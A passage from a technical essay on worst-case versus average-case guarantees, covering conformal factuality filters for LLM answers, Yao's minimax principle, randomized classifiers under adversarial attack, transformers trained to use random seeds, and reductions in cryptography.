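Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. They replaced some of the true claims in test answers with false ones that a model might plausibly produce. As the share of planted claims rose, the share of fully correct answers dropped well below the target. Planting enough false claims in the calibration answers too raised the share of correct answers again. But the scores could not separate the planted claims from true ones, so the threshold rose and the filter returned many more empty answers. They also calibrated on GPT-4's answers and tested on a smaller model's, and accuracy again fell below the target, most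 of all on math problems.

### Why no filter can promise this for every question

No useful filter can guarantee a failure rate below 10 percent on each question separately without assumptions about the data. Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), proved this for sets of labels, and the idea carries over to filters.

Take a question x that comes up with probability q, and a claim c in the model's answer to it. Imagine two worlds that differ only in whether c is true. The model writes the same answer in both and gives c the same score. The operator can tell the worlds apart only if x is among the n calibration questions, and the chance of that is at most nq. In the world where c is false, a filter that meets the guarantee at x keeps c with probability at most ε. So in the world where c is true:

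Pr [ the filter keeps c on question x ] ≤ ε + nq

For a one-in-a-billion question and 1,000 calibration questions, this comes to 10.0001 percent. A filter that meets the 10 percent limit on every question, whatever the facts are, must therefore delete a true claim on a rare question about nine times in ten. Under the original theorems, the intervals for numerical predictions have infinite expected length at almost every input that has probability zero. Common inputs are an exception because the operator can collect many checked answers to the same question and calibrate on those alone. Checking a proof of the individual answer would also avoid this problem, because the proof supplies information about x that the calibration set lacks.

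Vovk pointed out that the result still holds when a predictor uses its own randomness. A filter could return an empty answer with probability 0.9 and the unfiltered answer otherwise. It would fail at most 10 percent of the time on every question, but it would be useless. Yet the bound above shows that, on rare questions, no filter can give the same guarantee without assumptions and keep a claim noticeably more often than this one does.

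A weaker goal is a 10 percent limit on failures within every group that makes up at least 1 percent of questions. A crude way to achieve this is to lower the overall failure rate to 0.1 percent, by the same arithmetic as in Markov's inequality. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) proved in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that when no single input has positive probability, no assumption-free method gives substantially shorter prediction intervals than this one.

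These results don't rule out methods that make assumptions. If the right answer changes smoothly with the input, a method can use nearby examples, and its coverage (the probability that its prediction set contains the truth) approaches the target at each input as the amount of data grows. It's hard to say what smoothness would mean for text, where changing one name can turn an easy question into one the model can't answer.

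*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) bounds how many inputs can have poor coverage. For a 5 percent failure target, Markov's inequality implies that at least 90 percent of inputs have coverage of 50 percent or more. A bound that also uses the variance of coverage across inputs can be tighter. With a variance of 0.01, typical of Colombo's estimates on four datasets, it raises the 50 percent to 65 percent. But estimating that variance means pooling neighboring inputs, which again requires them to behave alike. Neither bound identifies which inputs have poor coverage.

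### Calibrating by group

The simplest remedy is to calibrate each category of question separately, which gives a 10 percent limit within each category. When Vovk did this for spam and legitimate email, the error rates were 5.2 and 5.1 percent. Each category needs its own calibration examples, and he suggested avoiding categories with fewer than about 100.

In the toy example, a separate threshold for obscure people would lie near the top of the range of scores for false claims about them, so the filter would probably delete most of what the model wrote about them. Cherian and colleagues, whose method also handles overlapping groups, saw the same pattern in the biographies they tested. The failure rate evened out across levels of popularity, and the filter kept fewer claims about rarely viewed people and more about popular ones.

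The operator has to name the groups in advance, and they can divide the questions only so finely. Barber and colleagues showed that if the groups can split almost any 2n + 2 inputs in every possible way, a guarantee for all of them is as hard to achieve as one for every conceivable group. The guarantee within each group is still an average, so a user can look for questions in the group whose answers fail.

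Even with good calibration, a high target probability can leave little text. With the target fixed at 90 percent, the filter kept an average of 24 percent of the claims in answers to medical questions, and 39 percent after Cherian and colleagues trained a better score. It deleted nearly all of an answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine. They propose letting the stated probability vary between answers instead. At 63 percent, the filter could keep almost all of the vaccine answer. The stated probabilities are calibrated on average, so among answers marked 70 to 80 percent, between 70 and 80 percent are correct.

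More recent methods are also designed to keep more of the text or to give a slightly different guarantee. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves one bound that holds on average and another that holds within groups. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) adjusts the threshold to the prompt and aims for a set of sampled answers that includes at least one correct answer.

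### Weighting the calibration questions

An operator who knows how future questions will differ from the calibration questions can correct for the difference with weights. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani and colleagues weight each calibration question by how common questions like it will be in future, relative to how common they were in calibration. Suppose obscure people will make up half of the questions in the toy example instead of a tenth. Each obscure calibration question then counts nine times as much as a well-known one, and the threshold rises until about 80 percent of answers about obscure people pass. Nearly all the others pass too, so the overall failure rate is again about 10 percent. Cherian and colleagues extended the idea so that the guarantee holds under every weighting in a family chosen in advance.

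Weighting works only if the operator knows the new mix of questions and the model is as reliable on each question as before. The mix must also be fixed independently of the calibration data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out, and an adaptive adversary violates that condition.

Even a known mix of questions can be too narrow for the filter to be useful. The new question also has a weight, and because its r is unknown, the method treats r as infinite, as *JAWS* (2022) sets out. Once this weight exceeds a tenth of the total, the threshold becomes infinite too. If a user will ask only one question, and that question is not in the calibration set, it has all the weight and the filter returns an empty answer.

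## Yao's minimax principle, from a search game to randomized classifiers

Rabin's error bound holds for every number because the program draws its own bases at random, whereas the conformal filter's bound holds only on average over questions. In 1977 the computer scientist Andrew Yao proved an exact relation between these two kinds of guarantee. For a fixed budget, such as a number of steps, the lowest failure probability that a randomized algorithm can guarantee on every input equals the lowest average failure probability that a deterministic algorithm can reach on the hardest distribution of inputs. *The Yao Principle (from Minimax)*, a lecture note from the Dutch research institute CWI, describes this as an equivalence between randomness inside the algorithm and randomness on the inputs.

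Theorists mostly use the principle to prove limits on randomized algorithms. It also helps explain when a learned system gains from making random choices.

### Searching for a marked box

In an example from *Lower Bounds for Randomized Alg*, lecture notes from Northwestern University, one of n closed boxes contains a dollar bill, and an algorithm opens boxes until it finds the bill. An algorithm that always opens the boxes in the same order needs n openings when the bill is in the last box, and anyone who knows the order can put the bill there.

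If the algorithm shuffles the boxes first, the bill is equally likely to be in any position in the order. The expected number of openings is (1 + 2 + … + n)/n = (n + 1)/2, wherever the bill is. With 100 boxes, that is 50.5 openings instead of 100.

No randomized algorithm does better than the shuffle in the worst case. Suppose someone hides the bill in a box chosen uniformly at random. Every box opened before the bill is found is empty, so the results can't help a deterministic algorithm choose a better order, and it needs (n + 1)/2 openings on average, or more if it opens a box twice. A randomized algorithm is a mixture of deterministic ones, so it also needs at least (n + 1)/2 openings when averaged over the hiding places. There must then be at least one hiding place for which it needs (n + 1)/2 or more openings on average.

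Randomness only halves the work here, but it can save much more. A two-player game that lasts 20 turns, with two possible moves at each, has 2²⁰, or about a million, final positions. An adversary can force any deterministic algorithm to examine all of them to work out who wins with best play. An algorithm that picks at random which move to explore first can often skip the other, since one winning move settles a position. By the bound in the Northwestern notes, it examines at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 final positions on average, for every game of this kind. The same notes use a random distribution of wins and losses to show that no randomized algorithm can guarantee an average below about 15,000.

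### The proof

The argument about boxes works for any problem with finitely many inputs and algorithms. One player, the designer, picks a deterministic algorithm that fits the budget. The other player, the adversary, picks an input. The adversary wins if the algorithm fails on it. With three boxes and a budget of one opening, the game looks like this:

| | Open box 1 | Open box 2 | Open box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
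| Bill in box 1 | pass | fail | fail |
| Bill in box 2 | fail | pass | fail |
| Bill in box 3 | fail | fail | pass |

The columns here are all the deterministic algorithms within the budget, rather than the coin outcomes of one particular system. If the designer picks a column at random, the result is a randomized algorithm. If the adversary picks a row at random, the result is a distribution of inputs. A designer who gives each column probability 1/3 fails with probability 2/3 in every row, and an adversary who gives each row probability 1/3 makes every column fail with probability 2/3. Yao's principle says that the two sides always meet in this way:

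min over R, max over x: Pr [ R fails on x ] = max over μ, min over A: Pr over x from μ [ A fails on x ]

R stands for a randomized algorithm and A for a deterministic one, both within the budget.

Half of this takes only two steps. For any R and any μ:

max over x: Pr [ R fails on x ] ≥ Pr over x from μ, and over r [ R fails on x ] ≥ min over A: Pr over x from μ [ A fails on x ]

The first step holds because the worst input is at least as bad as the average one. The second holds because R's average failure probability is an average over the deterministic algorithms that R mixes, and at least one of them does no worse than that average. The left side of Yao's equation is therefore at least as large as the right. The lower bounds above require only this easy inequality. It is often named after Yao, according to *Minimax Principle*, course notes from the University of Waterloo.

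Bun (2019), in *Distributional Complexity, Yao's Principle*, proves the equality using von Neumann's minimax theorem. By this theorem, in a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, neither player is worse off for announcing a mixed strategy first, if that strategy is chosen well. Suppose that for every input distribution, some deterministic algorithm fails with probability at most ε. Then the designer can keep the failure probability at or below ε when the adversary announces a distribution first. By the theorem, the designer can also do this when announcing first, so there is one mixture of algorithms that fails with probability at most ε on every input.

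The assumption allows a different algorithm for each input distribution, yet the conclusion gives a single randomized algorithm with a guarantee on every input. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to find that algorithm, because the optimal mixture solves a linear program with a variable for each deterministic algorithm and a constraint for each input, and both numbers are usually extremely large.

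The equality also assumes that mixing requires no extra resources. For instance, two people computing something together over a network need shared random bits to follow the same randomly chosen protocol.

### What the principle does not promise

The distribution in Yao's equation is the hardest distribution over inputs, and a test set rarely resembles it. For the boxes, it is uniform because the boxes are interchangeable. For the Miller–Rabin test, it is far from uniform because the composites that most often pass the test are rare.

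The hardest distribution also depends on the target failure probability. Suppose 90 percent of inputs are very hard yes-or-no questions and 10 percent are trivial. An algorithm that answers the trivial ones and guesses the rest is right 55 percent of the time with almost no work. To be right two-thirds of the time, it has to solve some of the hard ones, so this distribution is a hard test at two-thirds accuracy but not at 55 percent.

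Ben-David and Blais (2023) proved in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* that, for many models of computation, a single input distribution can give lower bounds for every target accuracy. If being right two-thirds of the time on every input requires complexity C, then being right with probability (1 + γ)/2 on their distribution requires at least a constant times γ²C, for every γ. In some of these models the bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Apart from the constant, a bound of γ²C is the best one could hope for, because an algorithm with a small advantage γ needs about 1/γ² repetitions before a majority vote is reliable.

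Finally, the adversary must be oblivious. An adversary who sees the shuffled order before hiding the bill will put it in the box that is opened last, and the search will again take n openings.

### Boosting: from every distribution to every example

Good average performance under every distribution of inputs implies good performance on every input. Boosting, a machine learning method, uses this fact to combine many mediocre rules into an accurate one.

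Suppose there are N examples with yes-or-no labels and, however someone weights them, a learner can find a rule that errs on at most 1/2 − γ of the total weight. In the game, the designer now picks a rule and the adversary picks an example. The proof above then applies with ε = 1/2 − γ, so some mixture of rules errs on each example with probability at most 1/2 − γ. A vote of the rules, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture, is therefore right on all N examples.

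The vote doesn't need many rules. If we draw T rules at random from the mixture, their majority is wrong on a given example with probability at most e^(−2γ²T), by the Chernoff bound. When this probability is below 1/N, Adleman's counting argument shows that some fixed choice of T rules has a majority vote that is right on every example, so the vote needs no randomness. Any T above ln N / (2γ²) works. For a million examples and rules that are right 60 percent of the time, 691 rules are enough.

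Boosting algorithms such as AdaBoost build the vote one rule at a time. They train a rule, increase the weight of the examples it got wrong, and train the next rule on the new weights.

The assumption is demanding, though, because the weights may fall on the few examples that are hardest for the learner to classify. If two copies of the same input have opposite labels and half the weight each, no rule can achieve weighted accuracy above 50 percent. The guarantee also covers only the N listed examples. Nobody can list every prompt that a chatbot might receive, and for new inputs the vote has at most a distributional guarantee.

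Sometimes training cannot remove the hard inputs. Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma, which Ben-David and Blais sharpened, concerns circuits, a simple model of programs of limited size. Suppose every circuit up to some size errs on at least a fraction δ of all n-bit inputs. Then there is a distribution, spread over roughly a fraction δ of the inputs, on which every sufficiently smaller circuit does barely better than guessing. Because the same distribution is hard for all these smaller circuits, choosing among them at random doesn't help.

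### Can a randomized classifier beat every fixed one?

Image classifiers have a well-known weakness. An attacker can often change a picture so slightly that people don't notice, and the classifier gives a wrong answer. Researchers measure this with the adversarial risk, where x is an ordinary picture, y is its correct label and x′ is an altered version within a permitted distance:

average over (x, y) of: max over x′ near x: Pr over coins [ the answer on x′ is not y ]

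This risk combines both kinds of guarantee, since it averages over the original pictures but takes the worst case over the changes. The attacker who chooses the changes is an oblivious adversary.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example on a line. Half of the data sit at 0 with label −1. The other half have label +1 and are split equally between the positions −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 to the left of −1/2, and another answers +1 to the right of 1/2. The attacker can fool either one on every point, so each has an adversarial risk of 1. If the system flips a coin to choose between them, the attacker must guess which way to move a point at 0, and succeeds half the time. The attacker can still move the points at −1 and 1 to 0, where both classifiers wrongly answer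 −1. The total risk is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4.

So the mixture has a lower risk than either of its members. But a classifier that always answers −1 has a risk of only 1/2, because moving the input cannot change its answer. Whether randomness helps therefore depends on which fixed classifiers the mixture is compared with.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, made this precise. They proved that:

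risk of a mixture = average risk of its members − average matching-penny gap

The gap is named after a children's game in which one player tries to guess the other's coin. For a given picture, it is the total probability of the members that can each be fooled by some change, minus the largest total probability of members that a single change can fool at once. In the example on the line, the gap is 1/2 at the point 0 and zero at the other two points. The mixture beats the best available member only if the average gap is larger than what the mixture loses by including worse members. In another example, the best straight-line classifier has a risk of 1/3, and an equal mixture of two such classifiers has a risk of 1/4.

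*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) gives a similar condition for settings where people alter their own data to get a favorable decision, as a loan applicant might. Randomizing helps if every fixed classifier has some risk and there are two best fixed classifiers for which no single way of altering the data works best against both.

### Two classes and three

If there are only two classes and no restriction on the fixed classifiers, randomness is unnecessary. Let h(x) be the probability that a randomized classifier answers +1 on x. For any threshold α between 0 and 1, define a fixed classifier that answers +1 when h(x) exceeds α. The best attack on a picture labeled −1 is the change that raises h the most, and this same change is the best attack on every threshold classifier. The randomized classifier's risk is therefore at least the average risk of the threshold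 classifiers, so at least one of them is as good as the randomized classifier or better.

In the example on the line, a threshold below 1/2 gives a classifier that answers +1 when either of the original two does, and its risk is 1. With a higher threshold, both must answer +1, which never happens, so the result is the constant classifier, whose risk is 1/2. The average of the two risks is 3/4, the same as the mixture's risk.

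The theorem has practical consequences for binary problems. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues showed that for every randomized ensemble (a finite mixture of classifiers), some fixed weighted vote is at least as robust, though it may be more complicated than the individual classifiers it replaces.

With three classes the theorem fails. Suppose there are three equally common pictures, A, B and C, each with its own label. The attacker can turn any two of them into the same blurred picture, but no blurred picture can come from all three. A fixed classifier gives each blurred picture one label, so it is right for at most one of the two originals. An original is safe only if the classifier picks its label for both of the blurred pictures it can become. At most one of the three can be safe, because any two share a blurred picture, so the risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that flips a fair coin between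 the two possible labels is wrong half the time on every blurred picture, so its risk is 1/2.

The three conflicts form a triangle. With two classes, triangles can't occur because conflicts arise only between pictures with different labels. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to analyze multiclass problems.

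### What happened in experiments

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, had earlier proved that for any fixed binary classifier there is a mixture with a lower worst-case score. This is consistent with the threshold theorem because their attacker incurs a penalty λ for each picture it alters. The mixture combines the original classifier with a second one built to resist the best attack on the first, and gives the second a weight below λ. The penalty for an attack that fools only the second classifier then exceeds the gain, while attacks on the first now sometimes fail.

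They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The baseline was adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures. The mixture used a network trained this way 80 percent of the time and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, the other 20 percent. Their attack used the mixture's exact probabilities.

| Data | Defense | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
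|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial training | 83% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | mixture | 80% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial training | 58% | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 | mixture | 56% | 40% |

These results are against one attack method, and Pinot and colleagues pointed out that their mixture had no certified accuracy. Meunier and colleagues reported a smaller improvement on CIFAR-10, just over one percentage point. Training two networks took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and training four took about twelve times as long. They thought the experiments required too much computation to support precise conclusions.

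Stronger attacks then undercut both training methods. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the methods inadequate, citing Dbouk and Shanbhag's *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022). Dbouk and Shanbhag's *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) examines when randomized ensembles are useful. One advantage is that a randomized ensemble is never less robust than its worst member, while a fixed ensemble that averages its members' scores can be less robust than all of them.

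Meunier and colleagues proved a version of Yao's principle for this game, even though the game has infinitely many classifiers and attacks. The lowest risk that randomized classifiers can approach equals the highest risk that an attacker can force without knowing which classifier it faces. But computing the best attack exactly is usually intractable, so measured accuracy only shows how well a defense did against the attacks tried. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) reduces the game to a table of known attacks and defenses, which linear programming can solve, but the solution is optimal only against the attacks in the table.

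Adversarial risk also covers only a single attempt, but an attacker can keep trying when the system uses new randomness each time, as with OpenSSL's primality test. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues deliberately left such persistent attackers out of their analysis.

A majority vote over a fixed list of random seeds can avoid this problem. Suppose the attacker can change a given picture in finitely many ways, and the classifier errs on each changed picture with a probability clearly below one half. By the same counting as in boosting, the vote will most likely be right on every changed picture if the length of the list is a modest multiple of the logarithm of the number of changes. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) uses a similar conversion from a randomized classifier to a fixed one. If the vote is right on every permitted change, repeating the attack is useless, even for an attacker who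 knows the seeds.

### Transformers that learn to use random bits

Pinot's and Meunier's groups built randomness into their classifiers. In *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*, von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network would learn to use randomness by itself. They added a string of random bits (a seed) to the input of small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The network could ignore the seed.

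A random seed gives a classifier no advantage under ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss. By the easy half of Yao's principle, some fixed seed always does at least as well on average as a random one. The objective used instead averages the loss over m seeds for each training input, raises the result to a power q, averages over the inputs and takes the q-th root. When q is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as q grows, it approaches the seed-averaged loss on the worst training input.

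Suppose one network always fails on 10 percent of inputs and never on the rest, while another fails 20 percent of the time on every input. The average failure probability is 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so ordinary training favors the first. With q = 2, the values are about 0.32 and 0.2, which favors the second.

They tried three tasks:

- **Recall.** The network reads 20 items, has too little memory for all of them, and must then return one on request. With ordinary training it ignored the seed and always failed on some of the inputs. Random behavior appeared at a q of around 16, and with q = 32 the network had some chance of success on every input.
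- **Coloring.** Ten points form a ring in an unknown order, and each must choose one of three colors while seeing only its neighbors, so that no two neighbors match. Random behavior gave a clear advantage once q exceeded 3.
- **Treasure hunt.** An agent searches a small grid for a treasure, much like the search through boxes. With ordinary training it took the same path every time. With the new objective, its path depended on the seed, and on average it reached the different cells at roughly similar times. It did much better on the worst treasure locations and almost as well on average.

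In the first two tasks, a majority vote over many seeds brought the success rate close to 100 percent, even on hard inputs. Networks trained with the same objective but a single fixed seed did worse on those inputs, so the improvement didn't come from the objective alone.

In the coloring task, von Oswald and colleagues also took a network with a fixed seed and sampled the colors from its output probabilities, which is how language models get their randomness. Although training had optimized these probabilities, the network did not match the one that received random seeds as input.

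Von Oswald and colleagues tested all 181,440 possible rings of ten labeled points. For a task this small, such a test can establish a guarantee for every input, up to the error from sampling seeds. But their main measure of performance on hard inputs was the 95th percentile, which leaves out the worst 5 percent. For larger tasks, the objective uses only inputs seen in training, so it gives no bound for a rare input that an attacker finds later.

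In the voting results, a vote over many seeds has far more memory in total than the single deterministic run it was compared with, because each seed requires a separate run with its own memory. Several deterministic runs that each stored different items could also cover the whole list. Training with m seeds takes roughly m times the memory and time, which von Oswald and colleagues named as a limit on scaling up the method.

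## Encryption: guarantees against every adversary, resting on unproven assumptions

Cryptographers define secure encryption through a game between a designer and an adversary, similar to the one in Yao's principle. The guarantee must hold against every efficient program the adversary could use, including programs nobody has thought of yet, with the probability taken over the system's own random choices. For practical schemes, every known proof of such a guarantee relies on an unproven assumption that some mathematical problem is hard.

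### The security game

The simplest version of the game has four steps:

1. The encryption program draws a secret key at random.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The program flips a fair coin to pick one of them, encrypts it, and shows the adversary the result (the ciphertext).
4. The adversary guesses which message the program encrypted.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so cryptographers measure how far an adversary A departs from that:

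advantage of A = | Pr over the key and coins [ A guesses right ] − 1/2 |

Because the adversary picks the messages, a scheme fails the test if it leaks anything at all about them. If the ciphertext showed whether a message began with a capital letter, the adversary would choose two messages that differ in that respect. The definition of security is:

for every efficient adversary A: the advantage of A is negligible

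"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length n. "Negligible" means the advantage eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every number c. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. If an attack has a negligible chance of success, repeating it any polynomial number of times still leaves a negligible chance.

The adversary is fixed before the program draws the key, just as the input in an every-input guarantee is fixed before the program draws its random bits. For each key there is an adversary with that key written into it, which wins whenever the program draws that key. With 128-bit keys, this has probability 2⁻¹²⁸. An adversary can also have any two messages written into it, so the guarantee covers every pair of messages.

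The definition has to leave out inefficient adversaries, because a program with enough time can try every key. A program that tries 2⁶⁰ of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys finds the right key with probability 2⁻⁶⁸, about 1 in 3 × 10²⁰.

In a stronger version of the game, the adversary can also ask for encryptions of messages it chooses under the same key. It can then break any scheme that always encrypts a message in the same way, by asking for the encryption of m₀ and comparing it with the ciphertext it was given. Secure schemes therefore need fresh random bits for each message, as well as a random key. The same applies to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt.

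### A cipher that needs no assumption

The one-time pad meets the definition for a single message without any assumption. Its key is a string of random bits as long as the message. The sender flips each message bit where the key has a 1, an operation called XOR, and the recipient flips the same bits back.

For example, the message 1011 and the key 0110 give the ciphertext 1101. An eavesdropper who sees 1101 can't tell whether the key was 0110 and the message 1011, or the key was 1101 and the message 0000. For each of the 16 possible messages, exactly one key gives 1101, and all keys are equally likely. The ciphertext therefore has the same distribution whatever the message is, and every adversary has an advantage of exactly zero, even with unlimited computing power.

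The drawback is that the key must be as long as all the messages the sender will ever encrypt, combined. If the sender uses the same key twice, the XOR of the two ciphertexts equals the XOR of the two messages, which reveals a lot about both.

Encryption that is secure against adversaries with unlimited computing time needs a key at least as long as the message. If the key is even one bit shorter, there are at most half as many keys as messages, so decrypting a given ciphertext with every key produces at most half of the possible messages. An adversary can choose m₀ and m₁ at random, try all the keys, and answer m₁ if any of them yields m₁. This is always right when the program encrypted m₁, and right at least half the time when it encrypted m₀, so the adversary wins at least three times in four. But trying all the keys takes far too long in practice, so a key shorter than the message may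 still be safe against efficient adversaries.

### A proof by reduction

Practical ciphers stretch a short key into a long one. A pseudorandom generator G is a fixed program that turns n random bits into a longer string. It is secure if no efficient program can tell its output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. To encrypt a message m with a short key k, the sender computes m XOR G(k).

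The security proof shows how to turn any adversary that breaks this encryption into a program that breaks the generator. Suppose an adversary A guesses right with probability 1/2 + α. A second program, D, receives a string s and has to decide whether it came from G:

1. D runs A until A names its two messages.
2. D flips a coin to choose one of them, XORs it with s, and gives A the result.
3. If A guesses the message correctly, D answers "generator". Otherwise it answers "random".

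If s came from G, then A is playing the real game, and D outputs "generator" with probability 1/2 + α. If s is truly random, A is facing a one-time pad, so D outputs "generator" with probability exactly 1/2. D therefore separates the two cases by α, and it runs barely longer than A. So if no efficient program can separate the two cases by more than 2⁻⁶⁰, no efficient adversary has an advantage above 2⁻⁶⁰ against the encryption.

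A proof of this kind is called a reduction, because it turns any solver of one problem into a solver of another. It covers even adversaries that nobody has invented yet, since D runs A without relying on how A works. But it shows only that the encryption is secure if the generator is. The generator's security is a hardness assumption, an unproven claim that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem on random instances except with tiny probability.

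Many reductions are less exact than this one. If D succeeded a millionth as often as A, a bound of 2⁻⁶⁰ for the generator would give a bound of only about 2⁻⁴⁰ for the encryption.

### Why nobody can prove the assumption yet

A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to invert, meaning that any efficient program given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. Secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, and the same is true of secret-key encryption with keys shorter than the messages.

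A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Andrews, 2011) sketches why one-way functions can't exist if the two classes are equal. For an output y, the question of whether some input starting with 0 produces it is in NP, because a program can check such an input by computing f. If P = NP, a program can answer this question quickly, determine the first bit, and move on to the second. After n such questions, where n is the input's length, it has a complete input that gives y.

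An unconditional proof of security would therefore prove that P and NP differ, which researchers have been trying to do since the early 1970s. Even if P = NP, the effect on encryption would depend on how fast the algorithms were, as Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. An algorithm with a running time of n¹⁰⁰, for example, is polynomial but too slow to be useful to an attacker.

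### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Even if P and NP differ, encryption may still be impossible. Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 paper *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* divides the possibilities into five worlds, any of which could be ours.

| World | What is true there | Cryptography with short keys |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as good | none |
| Heuristica | some NP problems are hard, but random instances are easy | none |
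| Pessiland | random instances can be hard, but there are no one-way functions | none |
| Minicrypt | one-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | secret-key encryption and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | public-key encryption exists | strangers can also agree on a key in public |

Impagliazzo illustrated the worlds with a teacher who wants to humiliate the young mathematician Gauss by setting him a problem he can't solve. In Heuristica, it might take the teacher a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day. In Pessiland, such problems are easy to find, but the teacher can't solve them either. Encryption needs hard problems that come with a known answer, since the intended recipient must be able to decrypt. In Minicrypt, the teacher can pick a random x, compute f(x), and challenge Gauss to find an input with that output.

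The worlds without cryptography would be good for machine learning. Impagliazzo explained that if there are no one-way functions, a general method can learn to predict an unknown efficient program from its inputs and outputs. The method works on average over any input distribution that a program can sample from, so it gives a distributional guarantee.

Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". Confidence that factoring large numbers is hard rested on "our ignorance" of a good method after twenty years of research. Peter Shor had just shown that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently.

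### Keys are random instances

A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances. Encryption needs more than this, because an encryption program draws its keys at random and might almost never hit those instances. In factoring, for example, a program that multiplies large primes together gets much harder instances than one that picks whole numbers at random, since half of all whole numbers are divisible by 2.

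Even and Yacobi designed an early cryptosystem that is NP-hard to break, meaning that a method for recovering every key would solve every problem in NP. Lempel then showed how to break it for most keys (Holenstein and Künzler, 2018, *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*).

Yao's principle implies that a hardest distribution of inputs exists, but it gives no efficient way to sample from that distribution, and a program that generates keys needs one. Holenstein and Künzler describe a 2007 construction for NP problems that comes close, but sampling from it takes somewhat more than polynomial time.

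### Lattices: from the hardest case to random ones

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found a problem whose random instances are as hard as the hardest instances of a problem about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, often in many dimensions, made up of all whole-number combinations of a few basis vectors. Finding the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice is easy to do by hand in two dimensions, but the best known algorithms take time exponential in the dimension.

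Ajtai's random problem is now called SIS, for "short integer solution". The solver receives random vectors whose entries are integers modulo q, and has to find small integer coefficients, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of the vectors zero modulo q. Ajtai proved that anyone who can solve random instances of SIS can also find fairly short vectors in every lattice.

In rough outline, a later form of the reduction starts with any lattice and draws many random vectors that are short, but long enough that their positions within a cell of the lattice are almost uniformly random. It rounds each position to a fine grid with q steps along each side of the cell. This gives random vectors modulo q, so the solver receives an ordinary random instance no matter which lattice the reduction started from. The reduction then corrects the original short vectors for rounding and combines them using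 the coefficients that the solver returns. The result is a lattice vector, and it is fairly short because the coefficients and the vectors are small.

In 2005 Oded Regev proved a similar theorem for learning with errors, or LWE, which is better suited to public-key encryption. The problem is to recover a secret list of numbers from slightly wrong equations. Suppose the secret is (3, 5) and all arithmetic is modulo 17. The random pair (4, 7) gives 4 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 47, which leaves remainder 13, and an error of 1 turns this into 14. The solver sees (4, 7) and 14. Ordinary elimination would recover the secret from a few exact equations, but here each step enlarges the errors until the secret can no longer be determined this way.

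To use LWE for encryption, the recipient publishes many such equations. A sender adds up a random selection of them and, to encode a 1, also adds about q/2 to the right-hand side. The recipient uses the secret to check whether the total is off by a small amount or by about q/2.

Regev's reduction uses a quantum algorithm, so it shows that LWE is hard only under the assumption that the lattice problem is hard for quantum computers. Holenstein and Künzler credit Brakerski and colleagues with giving the first fully classical reduction for moduli of practical size, in 2013. These theorems still assume that the lattice problem is hard for some lattices, but this is weaker than assuming directly that nearly all random instances are hard.

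### Why NP-hardness is probably out of reach

Cryptographers would like to base encryption on P ≠ NP alone. That would take a reduction from an NP-complete problem, one of the hardest in NP, to random instances of some problem. In 2003 Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan showed that a large class of such reductions is unlikely to exist, namely the non-adaptive ones, which fix all their queries to the solver before receiving any answers.

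An earlier case, due to Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow, shows the idea. Suppose each question in the reduction follows one known distribution, whatever the original problem is. A prover could then use the reduction to prove that a logical formula has no solution, by answering all the questions and supplying a solution for every "yes". The prover can lie only by answering "no" when the truth is "yes". If the prover does this often enough to affect the outcome, the share of "yes" answers over many runs falls noticeably below its known average.

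Short proofs of this sort would then exist for all formulas without a solution, given a little fixed advice for each formula length. Most researchers doubt this, because it would collapse a hierarchy of complexity classes that they believe are distinct. Holenstein and Künzler simplified two of the three parts of Bogdanov and Trevisan's proof.

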